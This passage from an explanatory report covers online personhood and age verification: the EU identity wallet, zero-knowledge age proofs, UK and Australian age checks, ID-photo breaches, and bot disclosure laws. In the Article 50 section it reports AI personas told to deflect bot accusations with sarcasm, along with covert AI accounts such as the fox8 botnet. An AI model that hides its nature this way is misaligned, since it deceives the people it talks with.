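| Proof of Humanity | Their face and voice | A video, a deposit and a wait of several days | People who can't spare the deposit or safely show their face |
| Pseudonym party | Their presence in a crowd | Travelling to each gathering | People who can't travel or attend |
| Invitation tree | Who invited them | Finding a member | People without contacts |
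| Small fee | Usually their payment details | Less than a minute | People without money or a bank card |

The fixed hour also suits some time zones better than others. Idena's sessions start at 8:30 in the evening in India but at midnight in Japan.

An invitation tree is probably the most practical of these methods for a small hobby forum, because members can judge the people they invite and a moderator can trace who invited whom by hand. It would suit r/changemyview much less, because that forum depends on strangers with opposing opinions, and people mostly invite others like themselves.

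## Government identity wallets, age checks and bot disclosure laws

Governments have registers of nearly everyone who lives in their countries, which no hobby forum or blockchain has. The European Union is using those registers to build an app that lets people prove single facts about themselves online. Britain and Australia already require some forums to check users' ages, often with documents or face scans. Other laws instead require bots to be labeled as bots.

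### The European wallet and its deadline

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app that holds digital versions of official documents, such as an identity card, a driving licence or a disability certificate. A 2024 regulation requires each of the 27 member states to offer at least one wallet to its citizens and residents, who can choose whether to use it. Manaila and Tullis explain that a state can build the app itself, have a company build it, or recognise an independent one.

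EU states must offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and almost all will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three had done so by mid-September. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the software company iGrant, still listed three states with wallets in production on 26 October. It describes Denmark's app as "Live / Pending", because the app can verify age and identity but lacks the wallet's other functions. Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027.

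Even a count of three states may be too high. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline, and that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The counts most likely differ because a few states have released apps that aren't yet fully certified.

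The largest platforms, but not small forums, will have to accept the wallet from users who want to log in with it. *eIDAS 2.0 · European Digital Identity*, an unofficial guide, gives late 2027 as the expected start date.

### Showing one fact from an identity card

Suppose Ana, from the earlier example, wants to join a forum for adults. Her wallet can prove that she is over 18 without showing her name or birthday:

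1. The government lists facts about Ana, such as her name, her birth date and "over 18: yes", and adds a different long random number to each.
2. It puts each fact and its random number through a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can reverse. It signs the list of codes and sends everything to her phone.
3. When the forum asks whether she is an adult, the phone sends the signed list of codes, the fact "over 18: yes" and the random number for that fact.
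4. The forum calculates the code for the fact, finds it on the list and checks the government's signature. It also sees the codes for her name and birth date, but can't tell what they stand for.

Without the random numbers, the forum could work out Ana's birth date. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates, so the forum could calculate the code for each one and see which was on Ana's list.

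This method hides Ana's name, but it doesn't stop sites from recognising her. The list of codes and the signature are the same wherever she shows them. If a gardening forum and a chess forum both keep a copy, they can match her two accounts.

One remedy is to give Ana's phone, say, 50 copies, each with new random numbers and a new signature, and to use each copy once. The two forums then have nothing to match. But the government signed all 50 and could have kept a record of them, so a forum could still learn her name by sending the government the signature it received.

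A zero-knowledge proof removes that risk too. The phone proves that it holds a list with a valid government signature and that one entry is "over 18: yes", without showing the list or the signature. Older anonymous credentials needed special signatures that governments and phone chips didn't support. Newer schemes work with the ordinary signatures already on digital identity documents, so nobody has to replace the documents. Google released one as open-source software in July 2025, and its designers reported that a phone could produce the proof in about 1.2 seconds. Other projects use the signed data on passport chips in a similar way.

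The EU regulation requires wallets to support techniques that prevent this kind of linking whenever a site doesn't need to know who someone is. It doesn't mandate zero-knowledge proofs. A group of cryptographers warned in 2024 that the planned design could not meet the requirement. Digital rights groups quoted in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) warned that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

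### Whether the wallet can limit people to one account

Ana can use the wallet to prove that she is an adult, but that alone doesn't stop her from doing so for thirty accounts. As with Privacy Pass tokens, better privacy makes this repeated use harder to notice.

Wallets can also create a separate pseudonym for each site. Because these pseudonyms use the technology behind passkeys, they let Ana return to her account but don't prove that it's her only account.

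A forum could demand each user's full name and birth date and refuse anyone it already has on record, but then no one would be anonymous to the forum. A better option would be to derive a separate code for each forum from a user's document number, as in Vozda's student prototype, with safeguards that stop the government from calculating everyone's code. That comes close to a personhood credential, but someone with two passports would get two codes, and a banned user could return after renewing a passport if the new one had a different number.

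For now, people can use the wallet to prove attributes. Using it to prove that there is one person per account would take an extra function that the regulation doesn't require.

### Age checks in Britain and Australia

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing it. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" no longer counts. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts several methods, including credit card checks, face scans that estimate age, and photo identification. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

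Reddit responded by asking British users to verify their age before they view mature content. They upload a selfie or a photo of an identity document to the company Persona. Reddit said it would store only the user's birth date and verification result. Persona promised to delete the images within seven days and would not see which communities people visit. Dividing the data this way is sensible, but users have to trust both companies to keep to it.

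In February 2026 Britain's data protection authority fined Reddit more than £14 million for what it did before the checks began, largely because it had processed the data of children under 13 without a robust way of checking ages. Reddit replied that the regulator was pushing it to collect more private information about every British user.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social platforms, including Reddit, to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding an account, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The law restricts accounts rather than particular material. Platforms may ask for government identification but must also offer another way to check age. Reddit estimates users' ages with a model and asks those who seem too young for proof of age.

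Two days after the law took effect, Reddit challenged it in Australia's High Court, arguing that it burdens political discussion and that teenagers are easier to protect when they have accounts with safety settings. Under-16s could still read Reddit without logging in. If Reddit extends its plan for a mostly logged-in site to Australia, they will lose much of that access too.

### Why face scans lead to document checks

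A face scan can only estimate a person's age, though it seems to spare people from uploading a passport. In a hypothetical case, the errors might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

| Real age | Passes if the cut-off is 18 | Passes if the cut-off is 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 79% | 12% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 79% |

With the cut-off at 18, one in five 16-year-olds gets through. Raising it to 23 stops nearly all of them but also rejects 88% of 20-year-olds, who then have to prove they are adults another way. Many of them will need to use a document, so stricter checks on children also increase the number of young adults' documents that somebody has to handle.

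### The Discord breach

Some people judged too young by Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, appealed by sending photos of their identity documents to customer support. In September 2025 attackers gained access to support records through an outside contractor. Discord announced the breach on 3 October and later said that about 70,000 users might have had photos of government IDs exposed. The attackers claimed to hold more than two million such photos, but Discord rejected that figure as part of an extortion attempt.

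The attackers also got names, email addresses and messages to support staff, so some documents could be matched to usernames. That is worse for a forum member than for a bank customer, whose name the bank already knows, because a passport photo matched to a username can connect someone to years of posts under that username.

A breach at Tea, an app where women warn each other about men they have dated, exposed about 72,000 images in July 2025. Around 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that women had submitted so that Tea could keep men out. Attackers therefore obtained photographs of women who had joined to speak anonymously.

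Both breaches involved images that a company had kept. An age proof from a wallet would have left nothing comparable to steal, because the site would have received only confirmation that the user was over 18. Deleting the images promptly would also have helped, but users can't check whether a company does so.

### Why proof of age is not proof of personhood

Age checks and personhood checks test different things. A 14-year-old is a person but fails an adult age check. A 40-year-old operator can pass it, then hand the account to a language model or use the same face to verify another fifty accounts. Neither the British nor the Australian rules require platforms to limit each adult to one account.

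Some age checks don't establish that a real person is present. Soon after the British rules began, users got past Discord's face scan with the face of a character in the video game *Death Stranding*. The game's photo mode let them change the character's expression when the scan required it. Better software can detect this trick, but the scan's developers mainly expected children who look older than they are.

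An age check may still raise an operator's costs slightly, as phone verification does. An "age verified" badge could also mislead readers in the same way as World's "human-backed" label.

### Child safety and anonymous speech

Supporters of age checks point to how early children see harmful material. The Children's Commissioner for England reported in 2023 that young people first saw pornography at an average age of 13, and that 10% had seen it by the age of nine. Shops have to check age before they sell alcohol, and a tick box on a website is not a comparable check. Age checks can be useful even if some determined 17-year-olds get around them, because a nine-year-old who comes across something by accident is much easier to protect.

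The evidence on results is less clear. Australia's regulator said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but one teenager can have several accounts and open new ones. In Britain, VPN apps topped the download charts within days of the rules taking effect, because they let users appear to be in a country without such rules. Some of those downloads surely came from adults who wanted privacy, so they don't show how many children got around the checks.

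Civil-liberties groups such as EFF object that a rule aimed at children makes every adult prove their age. British users reported encountering Reddit's age check on support communities, including one about sexual assault. Having to send a face scan to an unfamiliar company may deter someone from asking a question there, even if nobody misuses the scan.

People without identity documents have fewer ways to pass these checks. British government research in 2021 found that about 2% of voters had no photo identification. Face scans help many of them, but a young-looking adult may fail the scan and have no document to support an appeal. The European wallet won't solve this, because a state can issue one only to people it can identify.

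Britain's law also requires the services that Ofcom places in its top category to offer adults a way to verify their identity, and to let users filter out anyone who hasn't. Parliament intended this mainly as protection from anonymous abuse, though it would also filter out many fake accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the rules for that category in court and lost in August 2025, though the judge left room for another challenge. The foundation feared that verified vandals could stop unverified volunteers from correcting their edits. The filter also hides people who stay anonymous for good reasons, a weakness that critics see in voluntary personhood credentials too.

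### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Disclosure laws require no data from human users. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and three of its duties matter for forums. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system. The California law in the last row is much older.

| Duty | Who must comply | In force | Main exceptions |
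|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 | Obvious cases; crime investigation; systems built only for research |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Light editing; crime investigation; systems built only for research |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Personal use; text with real human review and a named person or body responsible; crime investigation |
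| California: don't use a bot to mislead people about what it is, in order to sell something or sway a vote | Whoever uses the bot | 1 July 2019 | Bots that disclose themselves; smaller sites |

The later date for marking comes from a law that amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay as a short grace period. That period has now ended, so all three duties apply in full.

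The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "AI bots on social networks" among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. AI agents must also reveal on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The AI Act doesn't use the word "agent", and Conventus Law, commenting on a draft of the guidelines, called their treatment of agents a meaningful expansion. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

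A system must also disclose its nature when someone asks. The commercial network that Anthropic exposed in 2025 told its personas to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm. This would clearly violate the rule today if the network reached people in the EU.

The exceptions allow some kinds of covert persona. Under the guidelines, the police may use an "AI-undercover agent" if the law authorises it. The guidelines also exempt systems developed and used solely for scientific research, such as a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human. A repeat of the Zurich experiment might therefore be exempt from Article 50, though research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

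Someone who copies a chatbot's comments into a forum by hand also avoids the first duty, because a person, not the AI system, sends the messages. A paid campaigner who publishes AI-written political comments probably has to label them, while a private individual who does so as a hobby is exempt. The campaigner could avoid the label by reviewing the text properly, including checking its facts, but someone would have to take editorial responsibility. The guidelines recommend publishing that person's identity and contact details, which few operators of invented people would want to do.

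Article 50 doesn't require platforms to find undisclosed bots that others run. The Commission only encourages them to preserve labels and help users recognise AI content. Releasing an open-source model doesn't create a duty to disclose either, but anyone who builds that model into a bot that talks to people can become a provider and so take on that duty.

A footnote in the guidelines connects this law to the identity wallet. A wallet could hold signed statements about whom an agent represents and what it may do, which a Web Bot Auth signature doesn't show.

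### California's bot law

California's law is narrower than the EU's. It defines a "bot" as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, automated. Using one is illegal only if the operator intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. The law covers only public sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, and it puts no duty on the sites.

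The law best fits cases like the fox8 botnet, whose automated accounts promoted cryptocurrency on Twitter. The Zurich accounts would almost certainly have been legal under it, because they sold nothing and supported no candidate. A comment campaign about a war would be a harder case, because a prosecutor would have to show it was meant to influence an election.

Lawmakers chose some of these limits to protect human speakers. An earlier version of the bill would have made platforms investigate and remove suspected bots. EFF objected that people wrongly reported as bots might have to reveal their identity to get their accounts back. Lawmakers dropped the requirement from the final version. This protects anonymous users but leaves the state to find the bots' operators.

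### Enforcement against covert personas

There seems to be no public record of a penalty under either law against someone who ran a covert AI persona. That isn't surprising for Article 50, which has applied for only four months. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities do most of the enforcement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Anyone affected can complain to these authorities. The lack of known cases in California is more significant because its law has been in force for more than seven years.

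The closest American precedent relied on ordinary consumer law. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission reached a $2.5 million settlement, most of it suspended, with the owner of Devumi, a company that had sold fake followers and likes. The operator of a synthetic persona is harder to fine than a named company with an owner and paying customers. An authority first has to work out that the persona is synthetic and then find the person behind it, who may live in a country that won't cooperate.

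Disclosure laws therefore probably most affect companies that sell chatbots and agents openly, because they have a reputation and money to lose. If those companies comply, their bots will be easier to recognise, but readers could then wrongly assume that every unlabelled account is human.
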